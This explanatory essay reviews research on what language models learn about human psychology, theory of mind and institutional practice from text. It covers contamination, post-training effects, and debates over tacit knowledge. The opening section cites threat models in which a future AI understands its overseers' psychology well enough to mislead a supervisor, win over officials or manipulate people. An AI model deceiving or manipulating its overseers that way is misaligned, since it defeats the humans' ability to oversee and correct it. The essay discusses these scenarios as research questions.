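# What language models learn about human psychology and institutions from text

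## What it means to know about people and institutions

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of books, web pages, forum posts and news. People wrote most of those documents, very often about other people, explaining why a marriage failed, how to appeal a parking fine, or what a nervous applicant should tell an interviewer. Researchers disagree about how much such a model knows about how people think and organisations work, and part of the disagreement is over what counts as knowing.

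The question matters to AI safety because some accounts of how AI could become dangerous assume that it will have expert knowledge of people. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra describes a hypothetical model that comes to understand the psychology of its human overseers. She attributes part of this ability to text prediction, which she thinks pushes models towards deeper principles such as "intuitive psychology". *AI could defeat all of us combined* describes the powers that the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines in a superintelligent system, including the manipulation of human psychology. Such an AI might have to mislead a supervisor, win over an official or get a request past an accounts department. These tasks require different kinds of knowledge, and text is a better source for some kinds than for others.

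### How a language model is trained

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are short strings of characters. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.7 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

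Nobody labels the important facts for the model during training. After the words "She apologised because she had forgotten his", a model that gives some probability to "birthday" predicts better than one that gives it none. Over a very large number of such predictions, the regularities that help tend to end up in the model's parameters. This stage produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or may add more questions of the same sort, since both patterns occur on the web.

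Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of instructions and good replies. Human raters then judge its outputs, and further training makes the outputs they preferred more likely. For "reasoning" models, developers also have the model work through problems in writing before it answers, and reward it when it succeeds. Methods that reward high-scoring outputs are called reinforcement learning.

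A current assistant owes its abilities to both pretraining and post-training, and the two stages depend on each other. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that a basic reasoning skill is hard to add after pretraining. Adjusting the whole model worked only when that training lasted about as long as pretraining itself. Developers are, however, increasingly focusing on post-training to improve capabilities, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report.

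### Five kinds of knowledge

An employee who wants her company to approve an unusual purchase may speak to the finance director before the meeting because she knows that people are slow to abandon a position they have defended in public. This is knowledge of general psychology. Researchers can test a model for it by asking how participants in an experiment behaved, ideally an experiment whose results appeared after the model's training ended. For such comparisons, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) built Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, they measured how much probability a model gave to the response each participant actually made.

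The employee may also know that this finance director distrusts consultants and always asks what it would cost to do nothing. Knowledge of a particular person needs a separate test, which compares a model's predictions of that person's responses with and without information about them. Binz and colleagues ran such a test by placing details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers before each transcript. The predictions hardly changed, with an effect between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. Richer material may improve predictions more. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 held open-ended personality interviews. Its assessments correlated with standard measures at up to 0.443, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between people.

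Published rules are the third kind of knowledge and the easiest to test. The company's purchasing policy requires two signatures for purchases above a certain sum, and anyone can read it. An examiner can give a model a set of cases, including awkward exceptions, and check its answers against the current policy.

Everyone in the building, however, knows that the second signatory signs whatever the first has signed, so only the first needs convincing. No policy records this. Unwritten local practice like this is partly tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words, or cannot. A written exam is a poor test of it because someone would first have to write down the answers, and the practices that staff can easily write down may not be the ones newcomers get wrong. A better test is to have the model work in a real organisation and count how often insiders have to correct it.

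In the meeting, the director goes quiet, and the employee drops her argument about savings and asks what worries him. Skill in live interaction shows only in an exchange with a real partner, and a good test compares what the partner believes or does afterwards with the result in a control group. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. Li and colleagues report that Riemer and co-workers distinguish "literal" theory of mind, which is predicting what a character will do from the beliefs a story describes, from "functional" theory of mind, which is adapting to an actual partner. Models that did well on literal tests did not reliably have the functional ability.

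Most adults acquire all five kinds together, by growing up among people and going to work, so competence in one is a fair guide to competence in the others. There is little reason to assume the same of a language model. A model might recite the purchasing policy perfectly but fail to identify whose signature counts. It may also imitate a finance director convincingly and still misjudge a real one. Li and colleagues distinguish using models to assess people from using them to simulate people, and the two uses need different standards of evaluation.

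### Contamination

A model may score high on any of these tests because its training data contained the test or close copies of it. This is called contamination, and a model affected by it can do well by recall.

Copies of the test file are the most obvious source of contamination, but *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists blog posts and teaching materials that reproduce the problems, post-training datasets that resemble the test, and developers who include test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) extends the term to new items drawn from the same source as the test. Developers commonly look for contamination by searching the training data for word sequences that also appear in the test, but *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this search cannot capture the influence of closely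 related material.

Models use test items that leak into their training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately added test items to pretraining data. The models memorised the items and scored higher as a result, and this effect grew with model size and with how often the items appeared.

Psychology is very prone to this problem because textbooks and magazines keep retelling the same classic experiments. A model that correctly reports how people respond to a famous dilemma may be repeating a textbook. With published rules, however, having read the rule is a large part of the knowledge, and the test is spoiled only if the model has also seen the worked answers.

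*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares the scores of 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four general benchmarks. Contamination raised the scores but seldom changed the order of the models. None of the benchmarks tested theory of mind. If the pattern carries over to tests that do, claims that one model outperforms another are fairly safe, but contamination makes it unsafe to claim that a model matches a human adult, since that depends on the model's absolute score.

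Rewording a question is an imperfect check for memorisation. A model that answers the original question but fails the paraphrase may have memorised the original. But *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports many cases of the reverse, in which models failed the original and passed the paraphrase, so some apparent contamination is probably sensitivity to wording.

The most direct remedy is to search the training data, which is possible only if the developer publishes it. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn did this in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) for the false-belief task, in which the test-taker predicts what someone will do based on a belief the test-taker knows is false. In their stories, one character puts an object somewhere and a second character moves it. They looked for the 192 versions of the test in the training data of OLMo 2, a fully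 open family of models. They ruled out some sources by type or date, checked web-crawl records, and found no copy.

Even without copies, the scores were hard to interpret. At the end of pretraining, the OLMo 2 model with 13 billion parameters was right 94% of the time when the first character had missed the move and the final sentence used the word "thinks". Accuracy fell to 19% when the character had watched the move and the sentence still used "thinks". Testing only the first version would have made the model seem very capable. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that "thinks" often marks a mistaken belief in ordinary writing, and that the model had learned this association along with the standard structure of such stories.

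### How much of a success belongs to text

Even when an assistant passes a clean test, the result doesn't show that predicting existing text was enough to give it the knowledge. Current assistants have also learned from human ratings and reinforcement learning, some developers train on users' conversations, and many assistants can search the web while they answer. An assistant that gets a city's licensing rules right may have just looked them up, and one that calms an angry customer has also been trained on the judgments of raters who marked down tactless replies.

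Ratings and sample replies are also mostly text. But developers commission them to shape the model's behaviour, while the usual argument about text concerns what people wrote for one another.

Testing the same model at successive points in its training is one way to separate the contributions. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) did this with false-belief stories, using OLMo 2 and an older family, Pythia, trained on roughly a tenth as much text. The Pythia models stayed at chance regardless of size. Of the three OLMo 2 models tested, the two larger ones improved, but only late in the main stage of pretraining. In the hardest condition, where the character is mistaken and no word such as "thinks" indicates this, the 13-billion-parameter model improved markedly after post-training. Rivière and colleagues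 conclude that language alone can produce sensitivity to beliefs, but that in these models it did not produce a robust ability, even after orders of magnitude more language than a person encounters in a lifetime.

Post-training can also make models worse at predicting people. Binz and colleagues found that base models predicted the participants in Psych-201 better than the assistants made from them in almost every direct comparison. The average decline was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it grew with each generation of the Qwen family.

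Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) report a similar result in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They used 120 pairs of base and post-trained models to predict 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. Base models did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In games played once, the result reversed, and post-trained models did better about four times as often as base models. Shapira and colleagues infer that post-training shifts a model's predictions towards how people ought to act. Such predictions are accurate enough for a simple choice but poor once grudges and reputations have built up. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) makes the same distinction between the responses people prefer from an assistant and those they would themselves give.

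A failure is therefore as hard to interpret as a success. When an assistant misjudges how people will behave, the information it needed may still have been in the text, and in the base model too. Losing that information in later training appears to be avoidable. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, which was further trained on records of human behaviour, and it predicted people better than its base model did, even on tasks new to it.

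### Present models and future systems

All of these results describe particular models, most of them modest in size, while the scenarios concern systems that do not exist yet. Cotra says explicitly that her imagined model differs from present ones. It also begins with prediction, but on harder and more varied material. It then learns to imitate human actions on a computer, and after that goes through reinforcement learning on a wide range of difficult tasks. Whatever it knows about its overseers would come from that whole process, so the performance of today's models, good or bad, does not settle whether it would have the expertise she imagines.

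Trends across models offer some guidance, but they are mixed. Binz and colleagues found that newer base models predict people better than older ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that larger models did better when a character was mistaken but worse when the character was right. The companies behind the strongest systems do not publish their full training data, so the models that outsiders can inspect most thoroughly are not the most capable ones.

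When a model lacks knowledge, the reason matters more than the size of the gap. If the training text contains the answer but the model learned too little from it, a larger model or better training may well close the gap. Neither would teach it local practices that nobody wrote down, such as whose signature is really needed at a particular company. A future system could learn this by reading the company's internal messages or working there for some months, but someone would first have to give it access.

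## Why predicting text could teach a model about minds

Cotra expects text prediction to push models towards "intuitive psychology". The argument is that writers' beliefs and aims affect which words they choose, so a model that represents those beliefs and aims can predict the next word better than one that does not. Training rewards better prediction, so over many documents it should favour models that form such representations.

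The computer scientist Jacob Andreas makes a cautious version of this argument in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). He claims that language models "sometimes infer approximate, partial representations" of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote a text, and of other people who appear in it. These representations, he claims, affect what the model writes next, much as a person's state of mind affects what they say. He does not claim that models are human-like in general.

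Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that predicting a person can take more intelligence than being that person. A person who makes a slip in conversation does so without effort, but a predictor would have to know them well enough to predict that particular slip. He calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human.

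Several readers objected to that step in the comments under the post. Being human is not a task with a top score, and we can infer little from the best score possible in principle about the score a particular network will reach. For example, Yudkowsky notes that the internet probably contains lists in which the product of two primes comes before the primes. Training therefore rewards a model for factoring the product, but he accepts that no GPT will manage this when the primes are large. Training still rewards better prediction beyond human level, but that doesn't mean a model will learn to predict that well. Yudkowsky would also be surprised if models that got good at predicting text ended up thinking as people do, so a model might predict people well without anything like human intuition.

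### Inferring the writer

Andreas describes the writing of a text in stages. A person has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I to communicate something, and produces an utterance U. Across a whole population of writers, the probability of an utterance is

p(U) = Σ p(B, D) · p(I | B, D) · p(U | I),

where the sum runs over every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions. The training data contain only the utterances. But the opening words of a document already narrow down who could have written it. If a sentence begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model has to work out what else a believer in sentient rutabagas would believe, although hardly anyone in the training data holds that view.

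Andreas tested this in a made-up world. He generated 10,000 short encyclopedia articles, each consisting of ten statements by one author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed everything in both, contradictions included. He trained a small language model on the articles and could then identify the type of author from the model's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he set the model's initial state to the average for one type of author, 89% of what it generated fitted that type. The articles carried no author labels, but keeping track of the type of author helped the model predict the next statement.

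He also cites experiments on real text. Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings, and one unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was good or bad. Holding that unit at its highest or lowest value controlled whether the model wrote a favourable or a hostile review. In another study, researchers edited a model's representation of a laboratory beaker so that the beaker counted as empty, and the model never wrote an instruction to pour out its contents.

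The aims a prompt implies also seem to affect a model's answers. On questions chosen because the most common answer online is wrong, models answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

These experiments make it credible that prediction alone can produce something that works like an attitude or a belief. But liking a pair of trousers is a much simpler state of mind than that of an official deciding whether to bend a rule. The beaker result is even weaker evidence, because a model can track what is true in a text without tracking who knows it. Andreas himself calls the findings narrow slices, useful for specific tasks.

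### A worked example

Predicting the next word in a story can require keeping track of what each character knows. Suppose Nadia puts her keys in the drawer and goes out. While she is away, Tom moves them to the cupboard. The story continues, "Nadia comes back and looks for her keys in the..." The likely next word is "drawer", because Nadia doesn't know that Tom moved them.

The next word is "drawer". A model that ignores beliefs has no reason to prefer either place, so it gives "drawer" a probability of 0.5. A model that tracks what Nadia saw gives it 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, the training penalty comes out in bits:

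- ignoring beliefs costs −log₂(0.5) = 1 bit;
- tracking beliefs costs −log₂(0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits.

Tracking Nadia's belief therefore saves 0.85 bits on this word. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) scored 41 models on stories like this by comparing the probabilities of the two locations, and 14 of them responded to what the character knew.

Very few words in ordinary text depend on somebody's false belief. If one word in 10,000 did, tracking false beliefs would lower a model's average loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per word. Early in training, a model can lower its loss much more by learning other things, such as grammar. This may partly explain why the OLMo 2 models that Rivière and colleagues followed became sensitive to beliefs only late in pretraining.

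### Cheaper cues

Any other method that gives "drawer" a probability of 0.9 gets the same reward. Suppose the story ends "Nadia thinks her keys are in the", and suppose writers mention what a character thinks mostly when the character is wrong. A model could then learn to name the original hiding place whenever "thinks" appears. Its loss on this story would be only 0.15 bits, and it would have learned something about storytelling without representing Nadia's mind. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspected an association of this kind in OLMo 2.

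Training can separate the two methods only through exceptions. If Nadia watches Tom move the keys in one such story out of ten, the model that relies on "thinks" still gives "drawer" 0.9 in that story. That leaves at most 0.1 for the correct word, a loss of about 3.3 bits. Its average loss over the ten stories is about 0.47 bits, compared with 0.15 for the model that tracks beliefs, so training still favours tracking. If the exception occurs in only one story out of a hundred, the model relying on the cue can give "drawer" 0.99. Its average loss drops to about 0.08 bits, which beats a model that tracks beliefs but is only 90% confident. A more confident belief-tracking model would do better still, but by at most about 0.08 bits per story.

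A model has to infer beliefs from their effects on the text, and Andreas notes that this kind of learning often settles on the wrong hidden variable. Some other obstacles he listed in 2022 have eased, such as the limit of a few thousand tokens on how much text a model could take in at once. This one remains, because more text helps only if it includes enough cases where the simpler cue gives the wrong answer. Fiction and testimony may well include many, since both often describe misunderstandings.

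Another gap in the argument, even for a model that uses no shortcuts, is that training rewards the model for predicting what people write about each other, and much of that is false. For example, if murderers in detective novels tend to confess once the detective has explained the crime, a model trained on those novels is rewarded for predicting a confession, whether or not real murderers do the same.

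### Children who get language late

Developmental psychologists have debated for decades a similar hypothesis, that exposure to language helps children learn to reason about minds. Most hearing children start to pass false-belief tasks at around four or five. By then they have heard years of talk about what people want and think, so it is hard to separate the effect of language from the effects of age and experience with other people.

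Studies of deaf children help separate them. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, note that 90–95% of deaf children have hearing parents who do not know a sign language, and few of these parents become fluent. The remaining children have deaf parents who sign, so they have fluent conversation from birth.

*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews studies comparing deaf and hearing children. In one study, deaf signers from hearing families, aged nine on average, passed an average of 1.44 of three false-belief tasks. Deaf children who had grown up with a signer at home passed 2.73, and hearing children half their age passed 2.52. The two deaf groups did not differ significantly in non-verbal intelligence or in teachers' ratings of their language.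 Continuing access to language seems to matter too. In Estonia, deaf children who had signed from birth scored 82% on a set of theory-of-mind tasks, the same as hearing children, if their school also taught in sign language, but 56% if it concentrated on speech.

Deaf people in Nicaragua began to create a new sign language in the late 1970s, and its early form had few ways of expressing another person's point of view. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, gave its signers a picture test. As Scientific American describes it, one boy moves a toy while another is out of the room, and the participant picks the picture that completes the story. Signers who had the richer form of the language, with signs for "know" and "think", more often picked the picture of the returning boy looking where the toy had been. Some signers without the relevant grammar failed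 such tests even as adults, according to de Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*.

Gagne and Coppola's study counts against the explanation that these adults had simply missed out on social life. They tested four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never acquired a shared language and communicated with their families through gestures of their own. All four had spent decades watching and dealing with other people, and they could correctly report what someone sitting opposite them saw. But they did not succeed on false-belief tasks, even ones that needed very little language. The sample is tiny, and some of the hearing adults without schooling who served as a comparison also failed.

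Language's contribution is less clear. De Villiers and de Villiers emphasise sentences such as "Miriam said that she baked the bread", which can be true even if Miriam baked nothing. Such sentences let a child think of a false statement as someone else's claim. Among 258 preschoolers, understanding these sentences was the strongest direct predictor of false-belief reasoning at the end of the school year, though vocabulary and self-control also contributed. The pattern may not hold for every language, since studies of Cantonese-speaking children found that they did not need this grammar to pass false-belief tests.

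Meristo and Surian set out several other explanations, and how far the parallel with language models goes depends on which is right. If conversation gives children the concept of belief, then a learner can build that concept from something in language, and a language model might do so too. If conversation only triggers an ability that children are born with, or gives them practice in using it, the evidence offers much less support for this idea, because a language model has no inborn ability to trigger. Late signers may also misunderstand the test question. Eye-tracking studies in which children weren't asked a question seemed to rule this out. In one, all ten hearing toddlers looked first to where a cat with a false belief would search for a mouse, while none of the ten with hearing loss did. However, other laboratories have struggled to replicate such tests.

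*Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure* adds some evidence from brain imaging. The study included 12 deaf children who were first exposed to American Sign Language up to seven years late. While they followed stories about people's thoughts, a brain region involved in reasoning about thoughts responded as it does in younger children. This is consistent with early language playing a role, but doesn't show what that role is.

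Even the explanation most favourable to language models involves conversation. A child who hears "you thought you fed the dog" while looking at an empty bowl can argue back, whereas a model in pretraining gets only the sentence. The model gets far more sentences than a child does, including many of the "she thought that" kind, but it can also learn the misleading association with "thinks" from them.

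### What organisations put in writing

The argument from prediction also applies to institutions. The reply to a request for money depends on who can approve it, who fears being blamed and what happened last time, so a model that represents these things should predict the reply better. How much a model can learn about them depends on the documents it is trained on.

Manuals, statutes and staff handbooks set out how a procedure is supposed to work. A model has many chances to learn these rules, because such documents are plentiful and law firms, advice sites and confused applicants restate the rules. But people who write manuals have little reason to mention the shortcuts that staff take.

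Transcripts of hearings and public inquiries contain more about how decisions were made. When a committee asks why nobody acted on a warning, the witness has to explain who received it and whose job they thought it was to act. But witnesses usually prepare, and they have careers to protect. Court records can go further because a court can order a company to hand over documents it would rather keep private. A judgment in a fraud case may spend pages on who knew what and when, which makes it a long false-belief story about real people. However, few disputes reach a judgment, and court files rarely include approvals that caused no trouble.

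Memoirs are the most likely place to learn how an organisation works informally, such as which adviser an official had to win over before the minister would listen. But most come from senior people writing years later, who tend to remember their own judgement as better than it was.

Internal email comes closest to recording ordinary work, but companies seldom publish it. The best-known exception is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. While investigating Enron, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released a large archive of employees' messages. The version researchers commonly use has about half a million messages from roughly 150 people, mostly senior managers. The research group EleutherAI included Enron emails, American court opinions and European Parliament proceedings in the Pile, the public text collection on which it trained the Pythia models.

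In the archive's messages, people chase signatures, soften bad news and copy in a superior to apply pressure. But the archive comes from a single company with an unusual history, and it omits whatever colleagues settled by phone or in person. If a manager writes "as we discussed, go ahead", a model can learn that approvals often look like this, but the message doesn't show what persuaded the manager.

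## The tacit and situated knowledge that critics say text leaves out

Some critics think that most of what people know about one another is never written down, and that collecting more documents would not supply it. They developed most of their arguments before language models existed, against rule-based computer programs or central planners, so each argument may not fully apply to a machine that learns from what people have written.

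### Knowing more than we can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually cannot say how. A witness can convey a face using a police kit of drawn noses and hairlines, but only by matching each drawing against her memory, and she cannot explain how she does that either. Polanyi also thought attention could disrupt such knowledge, as when a pianist falters on thinking about his fingers. He claimed more broadly that all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge. To apply a written rule, someone has to recognise a case it covers, and a second rule about how to recognise cases would raise the same problem.

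Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, made a similar argument against artificial intelligence in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Programmers at the time built AI systems out of explicit symbols and rules. Dreyfus argued that skilled people respond to a situation with know-how that comes from having a body and dealing with the world, rather than by following rules very quickly.

Rule-based systems had serious trouble with everyday skill, but language models work differently. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that no number of if-then rules can capture know-how in which many quantities vary continuously together. If so, the problem affects manuals and rule-based programs much more than neural networks, which store what they learn in their parameters. By the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus granted that networks learn without stated rules,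 but he doubted that one would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and had something like a human body.

Polanyi held that scientists need a sense, which they cannot put into words, of which problems are promising. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon replied in 1976 that a searcher needs only a way to generate candidate solutions and a test that recognises a correct one, with rules of thumb to guide the search. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) review the exchange in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, which argues for a computer memory they designed. They note that Go and theorem-proving programs support only half of Simon's reply. The programs do generate and test candidates, but their search is guided by learned numbers that nobody can translate into rules of thumb.

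A machine can therefore use knowledge that nobody can state, but it needs something other than instructions to learn from. The Go program had millions of games and an exact rule for who won. Someone learning to handle a difficult colleague rarely gets such a clear result.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Polanyi's examples mix together several obstacles to making knowledge explicit. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates three kinds of tacit knowledge by what stops people from making each one explicit.

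Collins says relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping it secret, or an expert may not realise that a newcomer needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Riders cannot describe how they do it, but physicists can in principle, and engineers can build a machine that balances. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Riding a bicycle through traffic requires it, because the rider has to know what a driver's glance means in that city. Collins claims that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but he allows that some genius may one day explain social life.

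Most skills involve all three kinds of tacit knowledge. Collins says that a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but that judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal takes collective knowledge, because the people who eat bread set the standard.

Collins's best-known case is the TEA-laser, a gas laser that several laboratories tried to copy in the early 1970s. He found that no scientist succeeded using only written sources, or with advice from a go-between who had not built one. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, explain one of the reasons. The laser needed a capacitor about as big as a car battery. A scientist working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench, but the long lead this required to reach the top electrode had too much inductance (resistance to rapid changes in current), and the laser failed. Scientists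 who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept the lead short, and they could do this without knowing that inductance mattered. Scientists understood the difference and wrote it down only later.

A language model trained on the papers of 1972 would have learned the mistake without the explanation that is available to a model trained today. Relational knowledge tends to get written down late, and by then people at the front of the field are relying on other things they have not yet explained. The staff of a newly reorganised department are probably in the same position, except that nobody may ever write down what they worked out.

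Céline Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge. This sounds like a direct contradiction of Collins, but she uses a definition from the philosopher Martin Davies. In his sense, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule is not spelled out anywhere inside it but a common internal mechanism produces the behaviour the rule describes. Davies set three conditions:

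- the system's inputs and outputs must mean something;
- one mechanism must handle all the inputs that share the relevant meaning;
- those inputs must have some property in common that sends them to that mechanism.

A network that had memorised every sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately would fail the second condition. Budding's evidence that language models can meet it comes from Meng and colleagues, who edited the parameters of GPT-J, an early open model, so that it placed the tower in another city. The model then gave the new location in reworded prompts too, and most unrelated facts stayed the same, as one would expect if a shared mechanism produced all the answers about the tower's location. Budding had to relax the third condition to require a similar property rather than an identical one. She also notes that other researchers could edit facts about as well in other parts of the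 network, so the mechanism's location is uncertain.

The location of the Eiffel Tower is explicit knowledge by Collins's standard, since any guidebook gives it. Davies's definition concerns how a system stores knowledge, while Collins's concerns how people pass it on, so Budding and Collins can both be right. Budding's evidence suggests that a model can act on a rule without containing a statement of it, but does not show whether a model can acquire knowledge that no one has written down.

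### Fluency without practice

Another of Collins's ideas supports the case for language models. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) describes people who are fluent in a specialist field's language but cannot do the work. Collins is one of them. He spent decades among gravitational wave physicists but never built a detector himself. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a gravitational wave physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine other physicists tried to identify which of the two was the physicist. Two chose Collins and seven could not tell.

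Collins's argument weakens the objection that a machine without a body cannot understand people who have one. He accepts that a community's language depends on the bodies of its members, but he holds that an individual can learn the language without having a body like theirs. His group's later experiments support this in the case of colour. Colour-blind people can answer written questions well enough to pass as people with normal colour vision.

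Other results from these experiments are less favourable to language models. People without perfect pitch were easy to catch when they pretended to have it. Collins thinks colour-blind people were harder to catch because they have lived since childhood among people who talk about colour, while few people grow up among those who can name a note on hearing it. He learned physics the same way, by talking with physicists. A language model is trained on far more physics writing than Collins has read, but it has not taken part in those conversations. Whether this matters depends on what physicists say in conversation but don't publish.

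### The paper nobody followed up

Collins and the computer scientist Thorne try to answer this with an earlier study, in which Collins sent a few gravitational wave physicists a paper attacking the standard detector design. Its author was a physics professor, and one respondent called it "professionally done". The physicists still recognised it as fringe science and decided not to pursue it.

Collins and Thorne list eight reasons why physicists disregarded the paper. Collins supplied the first, which is that training in a field directs a physicist's attention to some things and away from others. The physicists gave the other seven. They said the style seemed wrong. They had never heard of the journal, the author or any similar article by him, and he had achieved little in science. The journal and the paper drew on the same small circle of authors and citations. The paper was also a typical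 cranky attack on relativity, of a kind physicists had long ago stopped taking seriously.

According to Collins and Thorne, these judgements are almost entirely tacit, and physicists learn to make them mainly by talking in small, closed groups that language models cannot join. But several of the reasons behind the judgements leave written traces. Anyone with a citation database can see that a journal is obscure or that its authors mostly cite each other. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria in the written record, but they reply that physicists would not trust a statistical measure of relevance, because it would rule out every radical idea at the start. Physicists did consider one such idea, Joe Weber's claim that his type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had thought.

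That is a good objection to judging a paper by how often its ideas appear in print, but a model need not judge papers that way. The physicists also relied on shortcuts, and one of them mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. Collins and Thorne report no test in which a model judged the fringe paper, so their example shows how physicists decide but not that a model would decide differently.

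People's recorded behaviour can also contain rules that nobody stated, and grammar is the clearest example. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) wrote that people form acceptable phrases in their native language without knowing how, and that such abilities pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious emulation. Language models now form such phrases very reliably, and they learned to do so mainly from text.

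Professional judgement may be partly tacit, like knowledge of grammar. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 2.8 million texts with records of how people had judged them, such as which papers a conference accepted and which stories readers voted for. They ran a long automated search for the best criteria that can be put into words or code, and gave these to one model. They trained a second model directly on the texts and judgements. In academic peer review, the first model captured 64% of what the second could predict about prizes, 61% about acceptance and 58% about citations. When the two models disagreed about which paper was cited more, the second was right 4.4 times as often as the first.

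The gap tended to be wider when more people took part in the judgement, which fits Collins's idea of collective knowledge. Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge, although they ruled out several other explanations, including poorly worded criteria and weak models. Intuition is also a poor guide to which judgements are hard to put into words. On Reddit's joke forum, for example, stated criteria captured about 85% of what the fuller model could predict.

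A model can learn some of a community's unstated standards from what the community has rewarded. It needs a record of the community's choices, ideally including what people turned down. Conferences and patent offices keep such records, but a manager who decides in the corridor not to raise an idea leaves no record.

Collins and Thorne accept that access to speech could make a difference. They imagine placing a language model among the physicists to learn from their talk, as Collins did over 45 years, but think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. Collins lacked one too, yet the judges in 2006 could not tell him from a physicist. He and Thorne also count emails between colleagues who know each other as a continuation of conversation, so some of the talk supposedly unavailable to models already exists as text on private servers.

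### Whether the models improve or the writing does

Collins and Thorne also argue that when models seem to get cleverer, the intelligence comes from humans. Either people work out a problem and write about it, and the next models absorb the writing, or developers insert a correction by hand.

Collins and Thorne's main example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers a swap. The contestant should accept, because the first door has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car and the remaining one has 2/3. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still advised switching, although the contestant could see the car. About a year later ChatGPT answered correctly. Collins and Thorne presume that people had discussed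 Fraser's version online or that someone had corrected the model.

Collins then tried a version with opaque doors in which the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. He and Thorne say that how it did this "remains a puzzle". The result is hard to reconcile with their explanation, because probably no one had written about that version. The model had probably learned something more general about clues that reveal where the car is.

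In April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave 20 models a new version of the Monty Hall problem, in which the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game with a car and two goats. The host has opened a box with a goat in it. Asked whether the contestant should switch boxes, all 20 models answered yes. Collins and Thorne also gave the new version to a group of people, after explaining the original problem and its solution. They received 14 replies and set four aside, two because they gave no explanation and two because they disputed the original solution. The other ten people all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and needs no petrol. A survivor who wants a goat should stay with the first box, which has a 2/3 chance of holding one.

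The contrast is striking, but the test is small and the comparison uneven. Someone who has just learned the standard answer and then hears the question again with an apocalypse added has good reason to suspect that the apocalypse matters. The models did not see the standard question and answer first. They also probably had the relevant knowledge, since novels about the collapse of civilisation often depict people who need food more than cars. Asking the models directly whether a survivor would rather have a goat or a car would have shown whether they lacked this knowledge or failed to use it.

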